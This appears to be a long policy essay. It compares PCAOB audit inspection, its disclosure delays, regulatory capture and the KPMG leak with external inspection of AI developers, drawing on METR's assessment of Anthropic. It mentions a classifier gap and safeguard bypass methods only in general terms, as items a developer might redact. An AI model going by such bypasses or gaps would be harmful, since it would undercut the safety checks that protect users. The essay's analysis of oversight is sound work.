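Inspection findings reach investors late. For the reports that Lennox and Pittman studied, which the PCAOB issued up to the end of 2007, an average of 8.5 months passed between the end of an inspection and its report. In the PCAOB staff's 2026 example, the report comes out eighteen months after the date of the accounts. The firm would then have another year to fix any quality control problems the inspectors had criticized, so investors could learn of an unfixed problem no earlier than two and a half years after the date of the accounts.

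Investors also can't tell which audits were deficient. Suppose a firm audits 1,000 companies and inspectors report deficiencies in 5 of the audits. A shareholder in one of the companies learns only that its audit had at least a 1 in 200 chance of being deficient, which is hardly worth acting on. If the report named the five companies, their shareholders could ask the audit committee what the auditor had missed and whether it had since done the work.

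The most serious objection is that the Board alone decides whether a firm has fixed its quality control problems. Once the Board is satisfied, outsiders can't see the criticism or the fixes, so they can't tell a firm that had a dozen problems from one that had none.

The PCAOB still publishes some deficiencies. It released further portions of one earlier inspection report on 26 March 2026 and of two more on 1 September, explaining each time that the firm had not addressed certain quality control issues to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months.

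Three expanded reports is a small number for a regulator that inspects more than 200 firms a year. It could mean that nearly all firms repair their faults to avoid publicity, in which case the compromise works very well, or that the Board is easily satisfied. The PCAOB released an analysis of its past remediation decisions in August 2026, but readers can't use such an analysis to check whether a particular repair worked. Someone independent of the inspectors would have to read a sample of the closed cases.

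### How Deloitte's criticisms became public

Deloitte went through both kinds of publicity within four years. In December 2007 it became the first Big Four firm to receive a disciplinary order from the PCAOB. Such orders are separate from inspection reports and are public from the start. *PCAOB Censures Big Four Audit Firm for First Time* (Hamilton, 2007) reports that Deloitte paid $1 million and agreed to change how it identifies and handles doubts about its partners' work. The Board also barred a former Deloitte partner from registered audit firms for at least two years. Neither the firm nor the partner admitted or denied the findings.

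PCAOB inspectors visited 18 of Deloitte's American offices between March and November 2007, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The Board issued its report in 2008 without its criticisms of Deloitte's quality control. In October 2011 it reissued the report with nine more pages.

Posner's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte* summarises the findings. Inspectors found problems in 27 of the 61 audits they reviewed, and three of the clients had to restate their accounts. In all three cases, the auditors had not consulted the firm's top experts about the right accounting treatment. Too often, the auditors' only evidence on an important matter was what the client's managers had told them. The Board blamed a culture at the firm that tolerated this. It also doubted the firm's training, its supervision and the overall design of its audit methods, according to the trade publication Compliance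 Week.

Deloitte replied that the Board had mischaracterised its practices and was second-guessing reasonable judgments. Its chief executive said the firm had invested heavily in all the areas concerned. The Board acknowledged that Deloitte might have fixed the problems by then.

The criticisms of Deloitte therefore became public almost four years after the inspectors finished their visits, although the firm's 12 months to fix the problems ran out in 2009. After the 12 months, the Board still has to judge the fixes, and a firm that disagrees with its judgment can appeal to the SEC before publication. The criticisms would have been most useful to investors in 2008, when the financial crisis made many company accounts hard to trust. By 2011, investors couldn't tell whether the criticisms still applied, which was also unfair to Deloitte if it had since improved.

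### Whether clients react to inspection reports

The threat of publication matters only if someone acts on what the Board publishes. Lennox and Pittman studied companies' choice of auditor by counting the clients that audit firms gained and lost in the 12 months after each of 545 inspection reports. They left out cases where the auditor resigned, since auditors often resign to get rid of risky clients.

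| Weaknesses in the report | Reports | Firms that gained clients overall | No change | Firms that lost clients overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| One | 148 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Several | 149 | 32% | 34% | 34% |

Firms with several weaknesses lost clients more often, but they also gained clients more often, probably because they tended to be larger and had more clients coming and going. When Lennox and Pittman compared gains with losses directly, firms with clean reports did slightly better than firms with several weaknesses. The difference wasn't statistically significant, with or without controls for firm size, lawsuits and earlier growth.

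This result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The raw difference between clean reports and reports with several weaknesses is compatible with almost no effect, but also with a ratio of clients gained to clients lost that is about a quarter higher after a clean report. Only 10 of the 545 reports concerned the Big Four, so the study provides little evidence about the firms that audit most of the market.

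Lennox and Pittman argue convincingly that the response was weak because the reports were hard to use. The average report listed about half a weakness for a firm with one public client and more than ten for a firm with at least 100, mostly because inspectors reviewed more audits at larger firms. At the time, the PCAOB didn't disclose how many audits it had reviewed at the large firms, so readers couldn't calculate the number of weaknesses per audit reviewed.

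An earlier study by Hilary and Lennox found that, under the old system of peer review, audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. Lennox and Pittman found that the parts of the peer review reports that had influenced clients were the overall verdict on the firm and the description of faults in its quality control. Inspection reports offered neither, and Lennox and Pittman conclude that people knew less about the quality of audit firms under the new system. Peer reviewers were not strict, so a bad verdict stood out. Only 64 of the 1,982 peer review reports in the study gave anything worse than a clean verdict.

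### Reactions to published criticism and punishment

If clients care about faults in quality control, they should react when the PCAOB publishes a Part II criticism. Nagy (2014) found that they did, with audit firms losing market share after publication.

*Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* (2018) questions how far that result generalises. It uses a difference-in-differences comparison of audit firms' market shares and finds that clients seem to know about the criticisms, and whether the firm fixed them, before the Board publishes anything. This is plausible because the law restricts what the Board may release but not what a firm may tell its clients, and a client's audit committee can ask. If so, the delay mainly keeps the information from people who can't ask the firm, such as small shareholders.

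Both studies find that clients care about quality control, but they differ on when clients learn of a firm's deficiencies. If clients already know about them, publication does the firm little further harm, so the threat of publication after 12 months gives it less reason to fix them.

Disciplinary orders seem to hurt audit firms more. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, compared Deloitte with the other three Big Four firms over the three years after the order. Deloitte became less able to keep and attract clients, and its audit fees grew more slowly. But Boone and colleagues found little or no evidence that its audit quality differed from its competitors' before or after the order.

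So Deloitte lost business because of the order, but its work did not measurably improve. Perhaps its audits had never been worse than its competitors' and clients overreacted. Or perhaps the usual measures of audit quality, such as restatements, are too crude to detect a change. Aobdia's comparison of those measures with inspection findings makes this easy to believe. The study also follows only one punished firm, so its results could reflect other things that happened to Deloitte during the financial crisis. *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2019) examined two later orders against Big Four firms and again found little or no change in audit quality.

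Publication could help audit firms outside the United States. In *Regulatory Oversight And Auditor Market Share*, Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff found that foreign auditors inspected by the PCAOB increased their market share by 4 to 6 percent after their reports became public. Auditors with many deficient engagements, or with published criticisms of their quality control, did not gain market share. The gains were smaller in countries with strong courts and little corruption, where auditors have less need for an American inspector's approval.

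Investors may notice inspection findings that an auditor's clients ignore. When a listed company sells new shares, it usually has to price them slightly below the previous day's market price. Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues found that this discount was larger if the company used a small auditor whose inspection report identified deficiencies. The link was stronger for companies that few analysts followed, whose investors had less other information.

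Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from what they compare. Lennox and Pittman compared American firms with one another. The PCAOB could inspect all of them, so only the contents of the reports could set them apart. Aobdia and Shroff compared inspected auditors with uninspected ones, so a client could learn something just from the existence of a report. The studies also look at different people's reactions. A company's managers may be content with a lenient auditor, while the investors who buy its new shares want a discount for the risk. Finally, a clear verdict, such as a first-ever order against a Big Four firm, is easier to act on than a list of faults at "Issuer A" and "Issuer B".

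### Clearer reports

The British regulator publishes more information for comparing firms. According to the FRC's *Audit Supervision Reports*, the regulator published a separate report on each major audit firm from 2012 to 2025. In July 2026 it merged them into one annual review, which still gives results for each firm. The public can see that only half of BDO's inspected audits met the FRC's standard, and that EY had to correct severe deficiencies in its whistleblowing procedures. In the United States, the whistleblowing problem would be a Part II criticism, and it would have stayed confidential if EY had fixed it in time.

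Reporting publicly on firms' systems doesn't seem to have stopped the FRC from finding their faults, which counts somewhat against the argument that publication makes firms less candid with inspectors. One weakness of the FRC's grades is that readers may mistake a chance difference between two firms for a real one.

In 2026 the PCAOB began to reconsider its reports. It asked the public what inspection information they would find most useful and how reports should change if inspections concentrated on quality control, with comments due by 15 May (Wilson, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*). George Botic, who had chaired the Board until February, invited ideas for improving the public reports. The severity scale that PCAOB staff outlined that summer would address part of Lennox and Pittman's complaint by letting readers tell a failed audit from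 a minor lapse.

If inspectors spend more of their time on quality control, more of their findings will fall under the law's confidentiality rule, and the public could learn less from a better inspection. The Board can't change that rule. Mark Calabria, one of the Board's new members, said at the same meeting that he would be guided by the plain language of the statute, which leaves little room for interpretation on this point. To keep the public informed, Congress would have to amend the statute, or the Board would have to find measures of a firm's system that it can publish without criticising anyone, such as how many hours partners spend on each audit.

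### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI developers already negotiate with outside evaluators over what to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much Anthropic's own models are speeding up its research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test what each one can do.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

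METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR based this partly on an index that combines many test scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

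Readers can examine the index but not most of the evidence METR relied on. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and according to METR it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers speed up. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

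Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. He thinks METR had a stronger case than it could present. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to have the report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

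A subpoena would give the evidence to people who could question Anthropic about it, but not to competitors. This would be similar to how the PCAOB handles the confidential portion of its reports, which the SEC can read but the public can't. One important difference is that when an audit firm asks for confidential information to be removed, the Board decides, whereas Anthropic made that decision itself even though it was the company being inspected.

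### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

On the same day, METR published a review of how Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described this acceleration (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

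*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

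Both versions may be literally true, but a reader of the public one would have thought the company was safely below 2, though Anthropic itself wasn't sure of that.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. The report had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, citing evidence from elsewhere, but found that the report didn't adequately support it. For instance, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". This resembles a Part I.A finding, because the conclusion was probably right but the evidence in the report was too weak to establish it. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could see what the criticism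 had achieved.

Three months after this public criticism, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks. Publishing a critical finding that names the developer evidently doesn't have to end cooperation, though one company's behaviour is weak evidence, particularly when it kept the right to redact.

### Security-sensitive details and embarrassing ones

A developer has good reasons to keep some details secret, but it is also strongly tempted to withhold details that don't need to be secret. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a reader could do with the information. A detail is sensitive if it could help someone attack a system or copy a dangerous technique, but not if it could only make readers think less of the company.

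| Detail in a developer's file | What a reader could do with it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A working method of bypassing the safeguards | Misuse the model | Keep confidential until the developer closes the gap |
| A training method behind a jump in capability | Build a more capable model sooner | Keep confidential; show it to inspectors |
| Staff tested a model only with its safeguards on | Very little | Publish |
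| Staff dismissed an alert that turned out to matter | Ask why | Publish without employees' names |
| The company's estimate of a risk is uncertain | Judge the risk better | Publish |

By this test, Anthropic had an arguable case for redacting details of its research, since competitors could have used them. Its case for leaving its doubts about the factor of 2 out of the public report was much weaker, because those doubts would hardly help a competitor train a better model.

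Whether to publish a deficiency can depend on whether it has been fixed. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests or answers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this led the company to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Publishing an exact description of the gap would have been dangerous while it was open. Once Anthropic had closed it, the disclosure was mostly embarrassing, and other developers could learn from it.

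The table won't settle every case. "It would help our competitors" is a safety argument if faster competitors make the whole industry more reckless, but any company would also say it to protect its profits. The developer therefore shouldn't make the final decision. It could mark what it wants removed and give a reason for each item, and the inspector could decide, with a quick appeal to someone who has clearance to read the material. METR's review of the February report did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence out.

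Every published report should at least include a statement like METR's about what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In November METR could no longer write this about Anthropic. A reader who compares the two statements knows to rely less on the public evidence in the later report, even though neither statement reveals confidential information.

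### Forty decisions under a known weakness

An AI inspector who copied the PCAOB's 12-month deadline would give a developer far too much time. The vague wording in Developer A's safety framework, which led staff to test models with the safeguards on, caused 3 of its 4 weak decisions in one year. If the inspector gives Developer A 12 months to fix the wording before publishing the fault, the company will make about 40 more decisions in that time at its usual pace, 4 of them about major releases. If it waits until the deadline to fix the wording, it can expect about 3 of the 40 to be weak for the same reason.

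| Time until the fault becomes public | Further risk decisions | Expected number with the same gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90 days | 10 | 0.7 |
| 12 months | 40 | 3 |
| 47 months, as with Deloitte from the end of the inspectors' visits | 157 | 12 |

The first three rows count from the inspector's report, so they leave out the time spent writing it. If that took 8.5 months, as it once did on average at the PCAOB, Developer A would make another 28 decisions before the report was finished. The table also assumes the worst about Developer A, which could correct the sentence in its framework the same afternoon, although hospitals and banks that had bought its models couldn't know whether it had.

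A deadline can also be too short. Rewriting a sentence takes an afternoon, but the inspector needs to see several later tests before concluding that staff understand it. If everything is due in 30 days, the inspector will mostly receive rewritten sentences, with little evidence that staff understand them.

The inspector could split the deadline. Developer A would have to run the missing test before its next major release, on average about three months away, and would have longer to prove that the wider repair had worked. Tying the deadline to the next risky decision, rather than to a fixed date, also means that it comes sooner if the company speeds up.

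### Who should see a finding, and when

One part of the audit compromise, withholding the client's name, makes little sense for AI. The PCAOB withholds the name to protect a company that didn't do the deficient work. Under direct inspection, the developer both built the model and judged its safety, so there is no separate client to protect. Omitting the model's name would also do little to disguise it when a developer has only four major releases a year. Customers need the name to find out whether they are using the model.

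Different readers can get different amounts of detail at different times.

| Reader | What they would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's board and safety staff | Everything | At once |
| Government security agencies and other inspectors | Everything, under a duty of confidentiality | Within days |
| Businesses that use the model | The fault, the models affected and any precautions to take | Once the details can't help an attacker |
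| The public | A grade, the missing evidence, the developer's reply and a statement of what the inspector left out | Within weeks, and before the next major release if possible |

Findings about individual decisions fit this scheme fairly easily. For findings about the safety management system, the inspector has to choose between publishing at once, as the FRC does in its annual review, and allowing a short private period for repair. Immediate publication warns customers and lets outsiders judge the repair, but it may make staff less willing to explain how the company really works. A private period would protect those conversations, but a developer could use it to release a model to buyers who don't know about the weakness. Any private period should end before the next major release, and the inspector should publish the fault afterwards even if the developer has fixed it. Since a quick repair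 wouldn't keep the fault private, the developer would gain less from making one than an audit firm does, and the published grade would have to give credit for it.

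## Regulatory capture and the inspector's independence

An inspectorate has to decide which of Developer A's faults to publish, how long the others can stay private and whether the developer's repairs are good enough. Developer A will want those decisions to favour it, and it may be able to offer an inspector a better-paid job or persuade politicians to cut the inspectorate's budget. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees. In one clear case from auditing, PCAOB staff secretly helped a firm. It is still disputed whether the PCAOB as a whole has become too lenient towards the largest firms.

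### How capture differs from expertise, deregulation and error

Capture is a standing risk because an audit firm has far more at stake in a finding than any single investor does. A dropped finding may save the firm millions of dollars, while each of the thousands of investors who would have benefited from it loses very little and probably never hears of it. The inspector therefore hears mostly the firm's side. Even without bribes, an inspector who used to be an auditor, talks to auditors all day and expects to become one again may come to share their view of what matters.

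But an inspector can also have good reasons for a decision that pleases a company. Suppose an inspector drafts a finding about Developer A's missing cyberattack test and then drops it.

| Why the inspector dropped the finding | What this is | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who once worked at Developer A pointed to another test in the file that answers the question | Shared expertise | Independent experts who read the file agree |
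| The legislature has abolished the requirement | Legitimate deregulation | The change is public, comes with reasons and covers every developer |
| The inspector misread the file | Honest error | Similar errors hurt developers about as often as they help them |
| Developer A complained to the inspector's boss, who hopes to work there | Capture | Internal records show a sound finding and no good reason for removing it |

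In all four cases, the public sees only a report that omits the finding. Deregulation is also hard to distinguish from capture, because companies lobby for looser rules. A decision made in public can still be bad, but its opponents can respond to it and a later government can reverse it.

### How influence reaches an inspector

Companies can influence an inspector through hiring, information, funding, appointments and the review of findings. At the PCAOB, hiring is the most visible of these. *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, estimates from LinkedIn profiles that more than 40 percent of PCAOB employees in November 2019 had worked for a Big Four firm. The PCAOB can hardly avoid hiring from these firms, since few other people know how to read an audit file.

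Information can pass from a regulator to the firms it inspects through ordinary contact. POGO also found that KPMG leaders had met Board members privately, one or two at a time, at places such as the Capital Hilton hotel in Washington. The meetings gave the KPMG leaders a preview of the questions the full Board would later ask.

The PCAOB is better protected against financial pressure, at least from audit firms. Its main income is a fee on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), so no audit firm can punish it by withholding payment. But the SEC approves both the budget and the fee, so it can use them to punish or reward the PCAOB.

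The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reserves two of the Board's five seats for accountants. James Doty, a former chairman, objected in an interview for POGO's *Captured* that this leaves the profession "one vote away from domination". But the Act also limits accountants to those two seats, and an accountant who chairs the Board must not have practiced for at least five years before joining it.

Finally, someone can remove a finding after the inspectors have written it. The Board can revise a draft report, and the SEC can review the final one. Audit firms need this protection from mistaken findings, but both reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a finding was removed because it was wrong or as a favour to the firm.

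### The KPMG leak

In 2013 the PCAOB found that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected were deficient, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, the firm then recruited Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it.

Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied its list of KPMG audits to inspect that year, the areas inspectors would focus on and the criteria for choosing audits. On his first day at KPMG, partners asked him over lunch about the coming inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality at the firm, told him the next day to be "completely loyal to KPMG and KPMG only" and to remember who paid him.

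KPMG had already locked most of the 2015 audit files, so the list was useful that year mainly for helping partners prepare answers to inspectors' questions. KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict the next year's selections, and Sweet passed on what he knew about the PCAOB's selection criteria.

Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, still an inspections leader at the PCAOB, sent him confidential material while he was recommending her for a job at KPMG. She joined the firm in August 2015. In March 2016 another PCAOB inspections leader, Jeffrey Wada, missed a promotion and was furious. Later that month he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect.

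KPMG had already signed its opinions on these companies, but it was still within the 45 days that auditors then had to assemble their final files. Sweet and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes to the audit teams. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues that the firm was reviewing all 35 banks in an existing monitoring programme.

The edited files fooled the inspectors, who did not criticize how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for bad loans, although this was an old weakness of the firm. They even singled out two of the audits as examples to learn from. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six.

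If inspectors reviewed all seven edited files, and all 17 audits were equally likely to have the fault, the probability that all six faulty ones would fall among the ten unedited files is

C(10, 6) / C(17, 6) = 210 / 12,376 ≈ 0.017

or about 1 in 59. The editing therefore probably explains most of the difference, although the inspectors may also have looked harder the second time, when they knew about the leak.

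In February 2017 Wada supplied a list of 47 companies whose audits were still going on, which gave KPMG far more time to improve the files. Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use". One partner, whom Sweet had warned of a coming inspection, suspected where the information came from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which informed the PCAOB. The PCAOB had not detected the leak itself, even though one of its inspections leaders was the source.

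The Irish Times' *KPMG to pay $50m fine for using stolen watchdog data* reports that KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The settlement also covered cheating in training exams. Auditors at all levels had shared answers, and some had edited a web link to lower the pass mark and passed with less than a quarter of their answers right. An inspector of KPMG's management system who looked only at its training records would have concluded that staff were properly trained.

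None of the six criminal convictions lasted. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud, and Sweet, Holder and two other KPMG partners pleaded guilty. Wire fraud must involve property, but in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information of this kind isn't property. The government conceded that its evidence was no longer sufficient and dropped the charges against Middendorf and Wada. By March 2024 the courts had also thrown out the other four convictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served eight months in prison.

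A law on AI inspection could avoid this problem by making it an offence to leak or use an inspection plan, whether or not the plan counts as property. Locking audit files earlier would also have helped. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing an audit report, which leaves little time to act on a tip. But the 2017 list concerned unfinished audits, so a deadline for locking finished files would not have stopped KPMG from using it.

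### What former inspectors bring to audit firms

The KPMG case could suggest that firms hire inspectors mainly for their secrets. *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera, 2022) tested whether firms generally do this, and found that firms with more deficiencies hired more people from the PCAOB.

UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* describes an earlier version of the study. The researchers identified 104 people who had moved from inspection work at the PCAOB to senior positions at the 11 largest audit firms, and combined these records with the results of 2,361 inspections. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection hired roughly one more former inspector over the next 18 months than a firm with about 9, a large difference given that firms typically hired only one in such a period.

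The firms' inspection results improved, but usually not until the year after the hire. Hendricks and his colleagues had expected stolen information to help at once, because inspection plans soon go out of date, and training to take longer, so they concluded that the new employees mostly brought skill. Hires from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, had no similar effect, so general knowledge of accounting was evidently not enough.

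The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. KPMG hired Sweet in 2015 and edited the files in 2016, so its results also improved the year after the hire, and under the test, that improvement would have looked like skill. Firms that hire after an unusually bad inspection can also expect some improvement by chance.

Restatements are harder than inspection results to manipulate with a stolen inspection list. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) reports a study by Jagan Krishnan, Jayanthi Krishnan and Steve Maex in which clients of large audit firms that had hired former PCAOB employees issued fewer restatements. These firms' opinions on internal control were also more accurate for clients more prone to misstatement. In interviews, practitioners explained that PCAOB staff see how audits are done at many firms, whereas a typical partner knows one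 firm's methods and a handful of clients.

This is fairly good evidence that movement between the PCAOB and audit firms spreads expertise, though firms that recruit inspectors may also be improving in other ways. It is weaker evidence of how inspectors behave before they leave. An inspector who wants a job could go easy on a possible employer, or could impress it by finding faults that others miss. Hendricks thinks the second incentive may make inspections stricter. The effect probably depends on whether the firm values the inspector's skill or friendship, and a firm may hire someone for both reasons.

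### The PCAOB since 2025

Politicians can change an inspectorate faster than audit firms can. In May 2025, Republicans on a House committee advanced a measure to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC. The House passed it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what such bills may contain, ruled the measure out, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). In July, PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, and George Botic became acting chair.

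The SEC then removed four of the five board members, keeping only Botic, and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports. Board members have staggered five-year terms, which should prevent sudden changes, but the SEC can dismiss them at any time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally allowed dismissal only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*.

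The PCAOB's budget also fell by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million for 2026, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut to $350 million, about 12 percent less than in 2025 before adjusting for inflation. The 2026 budget reduced the workforce and cut board members' pay by roughly half, according to *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). Lower pay may make a later job at an audit firm more attractive.

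*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Investors' small individual stakes make capture likely, so losing an office dedicated to them could matter unless other staff take over its work.

None of this is capture by itself. The law gives the SEC power over the PCAOB's budget and board, and the SEC used that power openly. Atkins defended the SEC's oversight as a "crucial check" on the Board's considerable authority over audit firms, and called the PCAOB's fee a tax on public companies. A government can reasonably decide that inspections cost too much. The Board also openly proposed rescinding parts of its 2024 quality control standard, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

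It is harder to tell whether the new leadership has also made individual findings milder. The law firm King & Spalding, whose clients could benefit, told audit firms in July 2026 that "there has never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings successfully. But the PCAOB still publishes harsh results. In June 2026 it reported faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits it had inspected the year before, down from more than 75 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This is some evidence against general leniency, but it doesn't show how the PCAOB treats the Big Four's audits of public companies.

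### Kramer's doubts about the Big Four

Suspicion grew in August 2026, when the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the largest firms. George Kramer, a lawyer who had worked in the PCAOB's general counsel's office for 12 years, set out his doubts on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September. He knows the process from the inside, and may also feel some loyalty to the old PCAOB.

The rates below are the share of inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding. The 2020 and 2021 rates, which Kramer leaves out, come from Ho (2025), *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

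| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

EY's rate fell the most, from 28 to 5 percent in the last year. Kramer calculates that a fall like EY's would happen by chance once in 6,000 times, and one like the four firms' combined fall once in 14,000.

The numbers of audits in Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* make it possible to check this. Inspectors found 18 of 64 EY audits deficient in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025. Imagine shuffling all 128 files, 21 of them deficient, and dealing them into two piles of 64. The probability that the second pile contains no more than 3 deficient files is

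P = Σ C(21, k) × C(107, 64 − k) / C(128, 64) ≈ 0.00027, with k running from 0 to 3

or about 1 in 3,600. For the Big Four together, where the number fell from 50 of 255 audits to 20 of 256, the same method gives about 1 in 13,500. Kramer's figure for the four firms therefore holds up, and his figure for EY is somewhat too extreme. He also picked EY because it had the largest fall. The probability that at least one of four firms would show such a fall by chance is at most about 1 in 900.

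These figures treat the audits as independent random draws, which they aren't. The PCAOB chose most of them based on risk, and a bad manual or a good training course can affect many audits at once. Large swings are therefore more likely than the calculation implies, but luck alone is still a very poor explanation.

The calculation doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, because each would produce the same 8 percent. Auditors may have improved, the PCAOB may have selected easier audits, inspectors may have raised fewer points, or someone may have removed findings afterwards. The older rates also make the result less surprising. The Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, rising by 14 points, so it could presumably fall quickly too, whatever the cause.

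### Better audits, easier files or missing findings

The profession credits better auditing for the improved inspection results. The Center for Audit Quality sees meaningful progress in them, and the combined deficiency rate for the six largest firms fell from 26 to 12.5 percent. But the Center also repeats the PCAOB's caution about comparing rates between years, which applies whether rates rise or fall.

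EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion technology and training programme it launched in 2024. An EY executive told CFO Dive that the firm had standardised its audits, dropped unnecessary steps and focused on the main risks. EY began to use generative AI only in 2026, too late to affect these results. EY's explanation is plausible, but a firm would probably give a similar one if its inspectors had become lenient.

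EY also changed which companies it audits. *EY Shrinks Roster of Audit Clients in Bid to Improve Performance* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reports that the firm lost a net 19 clients in 2023 and another 17 in the first quarter of 2024, some because it chose to drop them. These losses are under 4 percent of its roughly 1,000 listed clients. But if EY dropped mainly clients that were hard to audit, the effect on a risk-based sample could be larger than their share of all clients, and the rate would have fallen even if no auditor did better work.

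Kramer suspects that the Board or the SEC removed findings, citing the dates of the reports. All four Big Four reports had the same date a year earlier, but in 2026 the Deloitte and KPMG reports were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. New board members' need for time to learn the job would hardly explain the gap, since they were able to approve two reports two months before EY's. Kramer thinks PwC or EY may have challenged draft findings.

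He thinks the Board is a more likely source of changes than the SEC. While the SEC reviews a disputed finding, the PCAOB normally publishes the undisputed parts of the report, but it did not do so here. The SEC would also have to find that the PCAOB had acted arbitrarily, which is hard to show.

Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, which raises an additional concern about EY's report. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about it. He has no evidence that they took part, and he admits his theory is speculation built on other speculation.

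The timing of EY's forecast counts against part of the theory. Bloomberg Government's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reports that on 1 October 2025, while inspections were still under way, EY announced that it expected a deficiency rate below 10 percent. That meant at most 6 deficient audits out of 64, and the final report listed 3. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had already told EY, the new Board could have removed only about three findings, out of a total drop of 15 from the year before. Ho reports that a week before EY's announcement, Botic had also said that rates at the six largest firms were falling.

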